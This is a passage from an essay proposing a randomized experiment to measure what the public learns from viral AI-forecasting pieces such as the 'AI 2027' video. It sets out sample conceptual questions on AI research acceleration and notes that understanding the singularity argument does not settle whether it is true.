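80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether the videos change what viewers do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading its website. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, so the organization can measure its audience quite precisely and still have very little idea what viewers gained.

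A randomized experiment could measure how much people learn. Researchers would recruit a representative sample of adults and randomly assign them to read Shumer's essay, watch the *AI 2027* video, see only a headline, or read something unrelated. About 300 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share who understand the idea. Everyone would then rate their own understanding, write an explanation and rate themselves again, as in Rozenblit and Keil's study. Markers who did not know which group each explanation came from would score it against criteria fixed in advance.

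The test should include cases that nobody could answer by repeating a slogan. For example:

- An AI company doubles its number of AI researchers each time its software doubles in efficiency, but each doubling takes three times as much research as the last. Do the doublings come faster or slower? (Slower, as in Forethought's toy model.)
- AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code. Does it follow that the company's research is five times as fast? (No, because research involves more than writing code.)
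- Could AI research accelerate while people still choose the goals? (Yes, if AI makes enough of the remaining work faster.)

Each question should have an "I don't know" option, to discourage the kind of guessing that led people to give opinions about the Public Affairs Act. A second test a month later would show whether people remembered the reasoning or only that it had alarmed them.

This experiment would show what people can learn from the essay when asked to read it, but not how many people learned from it in real life. To find that out, researchers would also have to test random samples of the public before and after a piece went viral, and ask who had seen it. But people who choose to read about AI probably know more about it already, so simply comparing readers with everyone else would overstate how much they learned from the piece.

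Even if everyone understood the idea of a singularity perfectly, that would not make the prediction more likely to be correct. Chalmers and Thorstad both understand the argument in detail but disagree about how much confidence it deserves. Whether fixed computing power would halt the acceleration depends on chips and algorithms, not on whether the idea gets 80 million views. Public opinion could still affect what happens by changing what voters, companies and governments decide to allow.
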